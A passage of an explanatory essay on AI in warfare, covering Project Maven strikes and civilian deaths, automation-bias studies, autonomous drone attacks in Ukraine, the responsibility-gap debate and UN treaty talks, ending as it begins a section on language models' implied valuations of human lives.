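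Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, judged the claim of civilian casualties "not credible" and ordered no formal investigation. Officials never contacted Barakat. An analyst had recommended adding any intelligence that showed the men were fighters, but Central Command found no record that anyone had done so. Central Command began a second review after NPR's reporting and said in 2024 that it was nearly finished, according to *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (NPR, 2024). Shabibi reports that the military never released the results.

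Maven correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, troops made the fatal mistake when they judged, in about a minute, that its passengers were hostile. Human approval was no safeguard because the people who approved the attack had little evidence beyond the van's direction and its failure to stop.

The software may still have contributed to the deaths by drawing the commander's attention to the van. But the troops were only about 340 metres up the road and might soon have seen it themselves, with even less time to decide. If the van had been carrying fighters, the same detection could have saved American lives.

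### Civilian deaths in Somalia

One incident cannot show whether Maven makes strikes more or less dangerous to civilians. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis of a larger set of strikes, in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) explains that Maven reached an airbase there in December 2017, and that nobody outside the military knows which later strikes used it. The analysis therefore compares all alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven arrived with those in the two years after. The last row is based on the counts summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026).

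| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Shabibi concludes that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The counts support that conclusion, but they don't show that Maven increased harm either. The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed.

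Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from an increase in strikes. At the earlier average number of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the increase in strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly 9 in 64 to 32 in 153, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

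Maven might have caused some of the extra strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets faster. But the rules had changed too. In March 2017 President Donald Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, the general who then headed US special operations in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for targeting someone "changed dramatically". The administration also let less senior commanders approve strikes. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike.

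Another difficulty is that troops barely used Maven at first, so the "after" period includes some strikes that it can hardly have influenced. The labels flickered on and off because the software examined each frame of video separately, and it marked far too many objects. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) recounts that the operators in Somalia found Maven useless and disconnected it. They started using it again after a contractor helped them, and on one raid it detected someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. Even then, more than half of its detections were wrong.

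A better analysis would divide the earlier period at March 2017, to see whether deaths rose when the rules changed or only when Maven arrived. It could also compare Somalia with a country where the US loosened its rules but did not use Maven. The best evidence would be a record of which strikes used the software, but the Pentagon rarely discloses this information.

### The case that Maven protects civilians

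Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. In August 2021, a US drone strike that did not involve Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. One member of the Maven team argued that they would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed putting AI on military drone feeds. Another, who had seen American forces fire on their own side in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot.

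The Kabul claim is partly plausible. An Air Force review found that a child was visible in the drone's video two minutes before the missile launch. Software that marks every person in view might have drawn someone's attention to the child in time. But the crew had spent hours mistaking an aid worker's errands for preparations for a bombing. A program that correctly labelled his car would not have corrected that mistake, and might have helped them follow the wrong car more reliably.

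A Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven complained that people always say AI will save lives without specifying how. Kraus answers that AI can spot civilians and warning signs that people miss, but considers the overall effect on civilian deaths unclear, partly because commanders may use faster targeting to carry out more strikes. If better software cut civilian deaths per strike by a third but doubled the number of strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by a third. The extra strikes might shorten a war or prevent enemy attacks, but anyone claiming this would need to provide evidence.

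### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations said the attack killed at least 175 people, most of them young children.

The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a US military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible for a targeting mistake. American forces were attacking an Iranian base next to the school, whose building had once been part of that base. Officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using such old intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require.

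Later reports suggest that people had several chances to catch the error. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on *Los Angeles Times* reporting, adds that the military missed a note identifying one target as a school. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone began an optional extra round of vetting. An official quoted by KEYT, a California television station, said that independent investigators had submitted their findings in April and that a further review was needed because the failures went back years.

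In July AP (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the findings.

None of these reports establishes what AI contributed. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* describes AI's role in the decision as unclear. The Maven Smart System helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, so it may well have been used in this strike, though it might not have been. If it was, it might have recommended the building as a target, or only displayed coordinates that officers had already entered and suggested which missile to use.

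These possibilities have different remedies. A flawed recommendation would require changes to the model, while old coordinates in a database would require someone to check every entry against recent imagery, perhaps with the help of software. According to the reported findings, officers created the coordinates and reviewed the targets, so human involvement did not prevent the mistake, whatever role AI played.

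### Whether there is time to check

Witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted decisions. Oliverio (2026) summarises their concern in the headline *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that the admiral then in charge of Maven's imagery work said the system could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including both choosing and dismissing targets. If 20 people divided those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough time to dismiss an obvious error, but it is not enough to find out who lives in a house.

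The pace was slower on the first day in Iran, when a thousand strikes in 24 hours came to about 42 an hour. At that rate, the same 20 people working without a break would have had 29 minutes for each. The military also had many more than 20 people and had reviewed targets in advance. The hearing's argument therefore applies best to targets that appear during a battle, such as the van at Barisha. Lack of time on the day is a weaker explanation for Minab, where the data had been out of date for years.

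### Whether people correct the machine

Even people with enough time may simply accept the software's recommendations. One officer told Manson he agreed with Maven's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." He may have been right each time, but a reviewer who accepts everything adds no protection. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation against one's own evidence automation bias, and several experiments have tried to measure it.

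*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, is the study closest to a targeting decision. Participants played drone operators. They briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or allies, then saw one again without its mark and had to say whether it showed an enemy or an ally. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. To make the task feel serious, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction left by drone strikes.

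The robot's advice was random, and the researchers had told participants that it could be wrong. Across the two experiments, participants still reversed their answers in most cases when the robot disagreed with them, roughly two times in three in the larger one. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

Suppose a targeting program wrongly marks 100 civilian vehicles as targets, and a reviewer working alone would recognise 70 of the mistakes. If she defers to the program on two thirds of those, she stops about 23 of the attacks and lets 77 go ahead.

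That figure may not apply directly to soldiers, because the participants were not trained operators and had only a fleeting memory to rely on. Someone who is unsure can reasonably defer to an adviser with a better record, but the participants made the mistake of deferring before they knew whether the robot had one. An army could reduce this problem by showing reviewers how often the software has been wrong in similar conditions.

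Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people's reliance on AI depends on their experience with it. About 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short introductory course might make reviewers worse. The sample represented the general public, so it is uncertain whether military training produces the same pattern.

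When people see the AI's advice may also matter. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge defendants in invented criminal cases with the help of a supposed AI system. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy, especially if they saw it before making their own judgement. Maven's users see its yellow box before they have made theirs. Judging first does not fully solve the problem, however, because Holbrook's participants did so and still deferred to the AI.

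The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published later in 2024. It pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were more accurate than the AI, and to make results worse when the AI was more accurate. The 2024 figures were 84% for analysts and 60% for Maven, so human checking should have been well worth having. If Maven now recognises objects better than analysts do, checking its labels may do less good. None of this shows that software is better than analysts at deciding whether the people in a van are civilians.

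### Approval or design

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, takes the argument further in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. He thinks last-minute human approval is least reliable where the stakes are highest, because soldiers in combat are rushed, tired and short of information. He gives the example of an operator assessing a white van in a combat zone, who knows little except that intelligence has linked a white van to a threat. The operator might look at the van's route, its timing and how it is moving. Santoro argues that if such clues are regular enough to guide a person, designers can build them into a model, which will apply them more consistently.

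The usual objection is that every battle is different, so no model can have seen enough similar cases. Santoro replies that a frightened operator hasn't seen enough either. He also argues that someone must decide in advance how to balance missed threats against dead civilians. If an army considers it nine times as bad to kill innocent passengers as to let a real attacker through, it should fire only when the chance of an attack is above 90%, but that threshold drops to 50% if it considers the two equally bad. A pilot with two seconds to spare would struggle to choose between those rules, and different pilots would choose differently.

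Santoro would have people set these limits beforehand and then watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as an unusual pattern of attacks. He would not rely on people to second-guess individual decisions in combat.

He is right that the balance of errors should be settled before a battle. His argument is weaker where it assumes that the reviewer has no more information than the system. A reviewer can sometimes get more by asking for a new photograph, telephoning someone or waiting to see whether a van stops. At Minab, a recent picture of the school might have been enough. Human approval is most valuable when the reviewer has evidence the software did not use, and the time and authority to refuse. Without these, approval is little more than a signature, as Santoro suggests.

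Design also can't replace individual checks entirely, because a design error, unlike a pilot's misjudgment of one van, repeats itself. A model that mistakes farm vans for military ones will do so on every road where the army uses it. Monitoring would eventually reveal the pattern, but only after some of the attacks, and only if someone investigates who died, and after Barisha the military didn't even speak to the survivor.

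Santoro accepts that if control shifts to designers, responsibility must shift too. Military law already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and he would extend those distinctions to the engineers who build a system, the officials who buy it and the leaders who deploy it. An engineer who ignored a known fault would bear more responsibility than one who followed sound procedures. This would be fairer than blaming only the final operator, as happened to Rafaela Vasquez after the Uber crash. But if everyone involved made a small, honest mistake, this approach could still leave a responsibility gap.

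It also requires records of what the software did. In February 2024 a US airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The strike was part of a night of attacks on more than 85 targets, and Central Command's chief technology officer said afterwards that Maven had helped identify targets. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a condolence letter. When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the technology officer had described.

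No one can hold an engineer or a purchasing official responsible for al-Rawi's death without knowing whether their system was involved. Supporters of Maven told Manson that it could improve accountability because it tags every piece of data, which would let investigators trace how a target reached the commander. The military could start by attaching that history to the record of every strike and giving it to whoever investigates any resulting deaths.

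## Autonomous drones in Ukraine and the question of who is responsible

With Project Maven, a person still gives the order to attack each target. Two drone attacks in Ukraine reportedly left that decision to software. The first killed Russian soldiers in 2024, and the second killed three civilians in July 2026. Philosophers had been arguing for twenty years about whether anyone could fairly be held responsible for such deaths.

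### The test near Bakhmut

Around mid-2024, Ukrainian forces reportedly sent ten small drones towards the front near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. In a setting called "Terminator mode", the drones cut their radio link, searched for targets and attacked what they found. New Scientist made the test public in June 2026 through an interview with the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, which Tom's Hardware summarises in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Nobody could watch the attack because the drones sent back no video. Piloted drones later flew over the area, and the Ukrainians concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

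The claim comes from one man who works in the drone business. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it and is unlikely to, since Ukraine officially has no weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Ukrainian rules also bar drones from making the final decision to attack a person, although officials at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

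Even if the test took place as he described, the piloted drones could show only what was on the ground afterwards. On a busy stretch of front, something else might have killed the soldiers. Nobody can tell, either, whether they were fighting, already wounded or trying to surrender.

The attack may not have been the first of its kind. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones with a similar mode in 2020, but did not establish that those drones had killed anyone on their own.

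### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence for the second attack is better. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that operators had directed the drone to that petrol station. Its software was supposed to find a target there by itself on the final stretch, and its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone never reached the tanks because it failed to get round a nearby building.

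Meduza's *NYT* (2026), another summary of the investigation, lists the reasons for thinking no person was steering the drone. It flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Drones of this type had cameras but no antennas. Inside them, investigators found a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its data were not encrypted, so they could see the terrain pictures the drone used to stay on course and code listing the kinds of objects it would attack.

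The code is the most important part of this evidence. A missing antenna shows that nobody was controlling the drone remotely, but a drone without an antenna could be flying to fixed coordinates, as cruise missiles have done for decades. Most of the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are not neutral. They showed reporters the computers from two other drones, and the article did not picture the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. The Times showed photographs of the computers to Nvidia, which confirmed that they were its products.

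Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine is running its own tests in Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov.

### A kind of target and a particular victim

In July the operators chose a category of target rather than a victim, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) puts it in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. Someone who chooses a victim looks at a particular person or object and decides to attack it, whereas someone who chooses a category supplies a description, such as "propane tank" or "soldier", and the weapon attacks whatever it matches to that description. The user can be quite sure about the description without knowing who will be there when the weapon strikes.

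Armies have long used weapons without knowing exactly who they would hit. A soldier who lays a mine does not know who will step on it, and a gun crew that shells a wood may never see anyone inside. But a shell lands roughly where the crew aimed it, so they can at least try to find out who is there. A drone that searches for its target could attack anywhere in its search area, so its user needs to know about the whole area.

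The size of the area a drone searches can matter as much as the quality of its software. Suppose a drone mistakes one in 500 harmless objects, such as water tanks, for propane tanks. If its operator confines it to a petrol station with three such objects, the chance that it would wrongly attack at least one is about 0.6%. If it searches a district with 1,000 of them, the chance is about 86%.

At Zaporizhzhia, people had chosen both the place and a fairly narrow category of target. Kokhanovskyy described a much broader category in the test near Bakhmut: "Everything it sees will be killed." That would include medics, wounded soldiers and surrendering soldiers, all of whom the laws of war protect. Using such a weapon would be defensible only where its user had good reason to believe that everyone was a fighter and would still be one when the drones arrived.

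### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People are normally responsible for what a machine does if they know how it will behave and can control it. When a lift falls, we blame whoever built it badly or failed to maintain it. But a machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias thought it would be unfair to blame them for that behaviour and unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines. Nobody would then be responsible for some of the harm these machines cause.

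Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who are trying to surrender. If a human pilot did this, it would be a war crime. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets, and they cannot foresee every choice it makes on its own. The commander sent the aircraft on the mission but did not pick this target and could not have known that the aircraft would. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense because it cannot suffer.

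Sparrow believes that a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who can act independently but are not fully responsible for what they do.

A death can be no one's fault without there being a responsibility gap. If a well-made shell goes astray and kills someone even though everyone took proper care, most people would call that an accident. Sparrow's case is more troubling because an act that would be a crime if a soldier did it seems to become an accident when a machine does it.

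### Who could answer for Zaporizhzhia

This argument can be tested against the strike of 6 July, although the entries below for the Russian side are partly inferred from the wreckage and the pattern of attacks.

| Party | What they probably knew | What they controlled | What they probably intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Which kinds of object the software would attack | Its training and testing | That it should find fuel tanks |
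| Nvidia | That resellers sell its computers widely | Its own sales | Civilian uses such as robotics |
| Operators | That they were attacking a petrol station in a city | The destination | To destroy the tanks |
| Commanders | That the system was experimental | Whether to try it over a city | To attack the city and test the drones |
| The Russian state | What its forces were developing and testing | Money, rules and supplies | To have drones that need no pilot |

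The operators seem to bear the most responsibility. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, and attacking one deliberately is illegal unless it makes an effective contribution to military action, for example by fuelling army vehicles. If the operators had no reason to think this one did, they intended an unlawful attack, and it hardly matters that the software would have chosen which tank to hit. Even with a military reason, they had to expect that exploding propane would endanger anyone nearby, and the drone might have killed more people if it had worked.

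The three victims died because the drone hit a building on its way to a place that people had chosen, not because the software mistook them for a target. A drone that could not recognise anything could have hit the same building. The strike may be the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians, but it is a poor example of the problem Sparrow had in mind.

Whoever approved the tests also bears some blame. Commanders could have found out on an empty range whether the drones fly into buildings. According to Ukraine, the commanders had been testing the drones over Zaporizhzhia for about two months by then, and may already have seen some fail.

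The programmers' responsibility depends largely on what they expected the army to do. Military fuel depots also have fuel tanks, so training a drone to find them does not prove a plan to attack civilians. But programmers who knew that the intended targets were petrol stations would not be excused by having warned the army about mistakes, as Sparrow's programmers could say they had.

Nvidia is much further from the deaths because it did not choose the target or build the weapon. It told the Times that it does not sell these computers in Russia and cannot track each one after resale. But Ukrainian intelligence reported in August that it had found the same kind of computer in a Russian cruise missile, with markings from March 2025, after the main export restrictions had begun. A company that learns this has some duty to check more carefully who buys from its resellers.

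Several people therefore appear to meet the usual conditions for blame, but it is hard to identify them and bring them before a court, as it is after an ordinary missile strike. If Russia ever punished someone, it might be the most junior operator, who would serve as the moral crumple zone for everyone above.

### Whether commanders close the gap

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich rejects one premise of the argument, that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. An officer can be responsible for what a soldier does under orders, even though the soldier pulls the trigger. He argues that a commander who decides whether to send the weapon can have enough control to be responsible in a similar way.

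The law professor Michael Schmitt argued in 2013 that people do not legally escape responsibility merely because none of them controls a particular attack by an autonomous weapon, since people decide how to program the weapon and when to launch it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that human control is an illusion when a drone flies behind enemy lines with no radio link, because nobody can check what it detected, even afterwards. This makes the case harder to prove, but it does not obviously reduce the commander's responsibility, because the commander chose to send a weapon that nobody could observe.

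Himmelreich's and Schmitt's replies are most convincing for crude weapons. A commander who launches drones that kill everything they see cannot claim to be surprised when they kill a medic. It is harder to blame someone who uses an accurate weapon carefully. A drone might attack the wrong target in 2% of its flights, for example, and kill a farmer when a commander sends it over fields that seem empty of civilians. The commander took a risk that may have been reasonable, and did not kill the farmer in the way a soldier who shot him would have. So the responsibility gap may widen as the weapons improve.

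With the same 2% error rate, the chance of at least one wrong target is about 18% over ten flights, and over 1,000 flights the army should expect about 20. These deaths are foreseeable, even though nobody can name the victims in advance. Whoever decided to make 1,000 flights accepted roughly that number of mistakes and can be asked to justify it. The farmer's family can question that person, although the decision does not make anyone guilty of murdering him.

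### Whether to delegate at all

In *Autonomised Harming* (2023), Linda Eggert asks when people may delegate decisions about whether and whom to harm, a question that arises before anyone can be blamed for a killing. Philosophers usually judge whether harming someone is permissible by considering rights and duties, such as whether the victim has done something to lose their right not to be attacked. Eggert points out that artificial agents have no rights or duties, so they are hard to fit into this framework. She then considers how the differences between people and machines might affect what people may delegate.

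A frightened soldier who fires too early may have an excuse, because the soldier's own life is at risk. A drone's users could set it to hold fire whenever there is doubt about a target, and would usually lose no more than a cheap machine. They therefore have less excuse for mistakes than the soldier does.

It also seems clear that delegating a wrongful act does not make it permissible. If it would have been wrong for a pilot to blow up the petrol station, it was wrong to program a drone to do so. It is harder to say whether delegation can be wrong when a human attack would have been acceptable. An academic who spoke to New Scientist about the Bakhmut test thought so, and called it a theft of human dignity. Many people also feel that nobody should die just for matching a description. But a shell does not consider its victims either, so someone who accepts artillery needs to explain why being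 killed by a drone is worse. Unlike a shell, the drone selects whom to kill, but it is not obvious why indiscriminate killing would be more respectful.

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), John Danaher defends some, but not all, responsibility gaps. In a tragic choice, every option wrongs someone or gives up something important, and whoever chooses is left with a moral burden. People can pretend that the choice is not tragic, make someone take responsibility for it, or delegate it. The person made to take responsibility may become a scapegoat. Danaher argues that delegating to a machine sometimes has an advantage over the alternatives, because no person has to carry the burden.

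This argument fits hospitals fairly well, and the Seattle dialysis committee gave doctors similar relief. It may also fit some military cases. If an air-defence system can stop a missile only by letting debris fall on one of two villages, it may be kinder to leave the choice to a rule than to make a 20-year-old operator live with having made it.

But Russia faced no such dilemma in Zaporizhzhia, because it could have left the petrol station alone. When an attack is optional, it is strange to want to spare the attacker's conscience, because the moral burden of killing helps restrain people in war. One Israeli officer who used Lavender said it made killing easier.

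### Intent, precautions and state responsibility

For most war crimes, prosecutors at the International Criminal Court must prove that a person acted with intent and knowledge. An honest mistake does not meet this standard, and carelessness usually doesn't either. It is a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

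Castellanos-Jankiewicz concludes that a commander is unlikely to face prosecution if their drone unforeseeably kills someone while nobody is watching. If each flight has a 2% risk of killing a civilian, for example, the commander does not know that any single flight will kill one, but some deaths are almost certain over 1,000 flights. A court that examines one attack at a time can therefore miss recklessness that is plain in the campaign as a whole. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent crimes by the forces under their command, but this rule doesn't help much here because a drone can't commit a crime.

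The attack on the petrol station would be easier to prosecute than the one on the farmer, because the operators selected the station. The International Criminal Court can prosecute Russians for crimes on Ukrainian territory because Ukraine is a member, although Russia has never joined. In 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for senior Russian officers over missile attacks on Ukraine's electricity system. Those warrants concerned the choice of targets, and prosecutors did not need to show that an officer had any particular victim in mind.

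The rule of proportionality and the duty to take feasible precautions also apply to autonomous weapons, as they do to any other weapon. These precautions include cancelling an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not a military one. Someone can break these rules by being careless, even without criminal intent.

Nobody can call back a drone that has no antenna, so its attack is very hard to cancel. Many missiles can't be called back either, but less can go wrong when a missile is heading for a fixed point. If nobody can check the target during the flight, the checks have to happen before launch. The planners could limit the drone to a small area and a few minutes, or program it to abandon the attack if it detects people near the tanks. Human approval in the final seconds is only one possible precaution, and the experiments on automation bias suggest it isn't always a good one.

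Finally, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces under the 1977 treaty that contains the rules on precautions, which both Russia and Ukraine have joined. The treaty also requires the state to pay compensation for violations where appropriate. A claimant does not have to identify a guilty officer, or even show that there was one. If the attack on the petrol station broke the laws of war, Russia owes reparation even if nobody understands why the drone hit the building.

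State responsibility thus closes much of the gap in law, but in practice no court can force Russia to pay. The Council of Europe set up a Register of Damage in 2023 to record claims for harm caused by the invasion, including deaths, but the register does not pay them. Any compensation would also come from a state treasury, while Sparrow wanted a person to be held responsible. For the families, compensation may still be worth more than the conviction of a junior operator.

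### The talks at the United Nations

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols already restrict mines and ban blinding lasers. Its 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts, known as the GGE on LAWS, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording left open whether the instrument would be a binding treaty or only a declaration. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, provisionally characterised a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. If the reports are right, the drones near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia would both fit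 this description.

The experts adopted their final report on Friday 4 September 2026, their chair later told a United Nations meeting. The Dutch foreign minister announced it the next day as an agreement by 128 countries, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Countries still disagreed about what to do with the text. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts more than 70 countries that wanted to use the experts' work as a basis for negotiations. A year earlier, 42 had said so in a joint statement. But Turkey insisted that the work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, according to a United Nations transcript. It also denied that the text's references to human judgement and control create any new legal standard or require constant human control of a weapon.

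In October, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. No country has a veto in the committee, which helps to explain why support looks so much stronger in New York than in Geneva. But the committee only recommends resolutions to the full Assembly, whose disarmament resolutions are not binding.

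The members of the weapons convention then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a set of rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. According to Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency quoted in Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026), the countries avoided the word "negotiate" and dropped "prohibitions and restrictions" because Russia insisted. Russia had also blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so the conference never formally adopted an agenda and spent the whole week in informal talks.

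The new wording goes slightly further than the old. The experts' task was to formulate elements of an instrument, and the task for 2027 and 2028 is to elaborate the instrument itself. Its legal force is still undecided, and it still needs everyone's consent. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

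Supporters of a treaty include Pope Leo XIV and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. They want rules before the weapons become too common to control. The International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a complete ban on autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a treaty to go further than the experts' report, which assigns no responsibility to the companies that build the systems. He also thinks the report does too little about drones that lose contact, because people can affect what they do only through decisions made before launch.

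The United States and Russia led the resistance to a treaty. Opponents generally argue that the existing laws of war are sufficient and already apply to every weapon. Critics suspect that the major military powers mainly want to keep their lead and their freedom to develop such weapons. Gerald Mako, who wrote the article in Small Wars Journal, is not enthusiastic about autonomous killing, but he doubts the value of a total ban that adversaries may ignore. He wants the United States to promote international standards for testing and accountability, with a person always involved in the decision to kill.

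The opponents have a point about Zaporizhzhia, because the law already forbids deliberate attacks on civilian petrol stations, and another treaty would probably not stop a government willing to order them. New rules could do more where existing law is vague. They could limit how large an area a drone may search and for how long, and require it to record what its sensors detected and what triggered the attack. These records would help identify who was responsible for a strike, which is where the present rules work worst.

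Countries that want binding rules could negotiate them outside the Geneva forum, as they did for the 1997 landmine and 2008 cluster bomb treaties after slow progress there. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous drones would face the same pressure, especially in Ukraine, which has supported UN resolutions on human control and is also testing drones that operate without it. Rauf expects supporters of such a treaty to wait for the results of the next two years of talks before deciding whether to leave the forum.

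## Language models asked to rank human lives

Developers train a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict text in a huge collection of writing, then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers and other feedback. Nobody writes down how much a year of one patient's life should count against a year of another's, but the model will usually pick one when asked which of two patients should get a kidney.

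The liver score had a published formula, so a surgeon could build a calculator that showed how age changed a patient's rank. A language model has no such formula, which makes it harder to find out what it favours. Researchers have to ask it many questions and work backwards from its answers. DARPA's In the Moment programme gave models a person's priorities to copy, but most of the studies below look at what models do without such instructions.

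### From choices to exchange rates

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth, and gave pairs of them to 23 models. The prompt asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only the answers "A" or "B". The team usually repeated each prompt ten times, and swapped the order of the options.

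They then gave each outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more often the model picks that outcome. Because the answers vary, each utility has a mean (μ) and a variance (σ²). The chance that the model picks outcome x over outcome y is

**P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))**

where Φ converts the gap into a probability using the normal distribution. If the two means are equal, the chance is 50%. "Preferring" an outcome here only means picking it more often.

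To compare lives, the researchers varied the number of people in each outcome and fitted a curve for each country. The curve is U(N) = a ln N + b, where U is utility, N is the number of lives and ln is the natural logarithm. The exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as one life in another.

Suppose two invented countries, Xland and Yland, both have an a of 0.5, but b is 0.2 for Xland and 1.0 for Yland. One life in Yland has a utility of 1.0, since ln 1 is zero. The number of lives in Xland with the same utility, N, satisfies 0.5 ln N + 0.2 = 1.0, so ln N = 1.6 and N is about 5. The model's answers therefore imply that about five lives in Xland are worth one in Yland.

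An exchange rate of 5 could reflect fairly mild preferences, even though it sounds like extreme prejudice. If the two variances add up to 1, the model would pick one person from Yland over one from Xland 79% of the time. Utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, so small differences in utility correspond to large differences in lives. Halving the gap between the countries from 0.8 to 0.4 would cut the exchange rate from 5 to about 2.2. The curve also implies that saving 2,000 people instead of 1,000 adds no more utility than saving two instead of one, which would make it a poor basis for disaster planning.

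### What the answers implied

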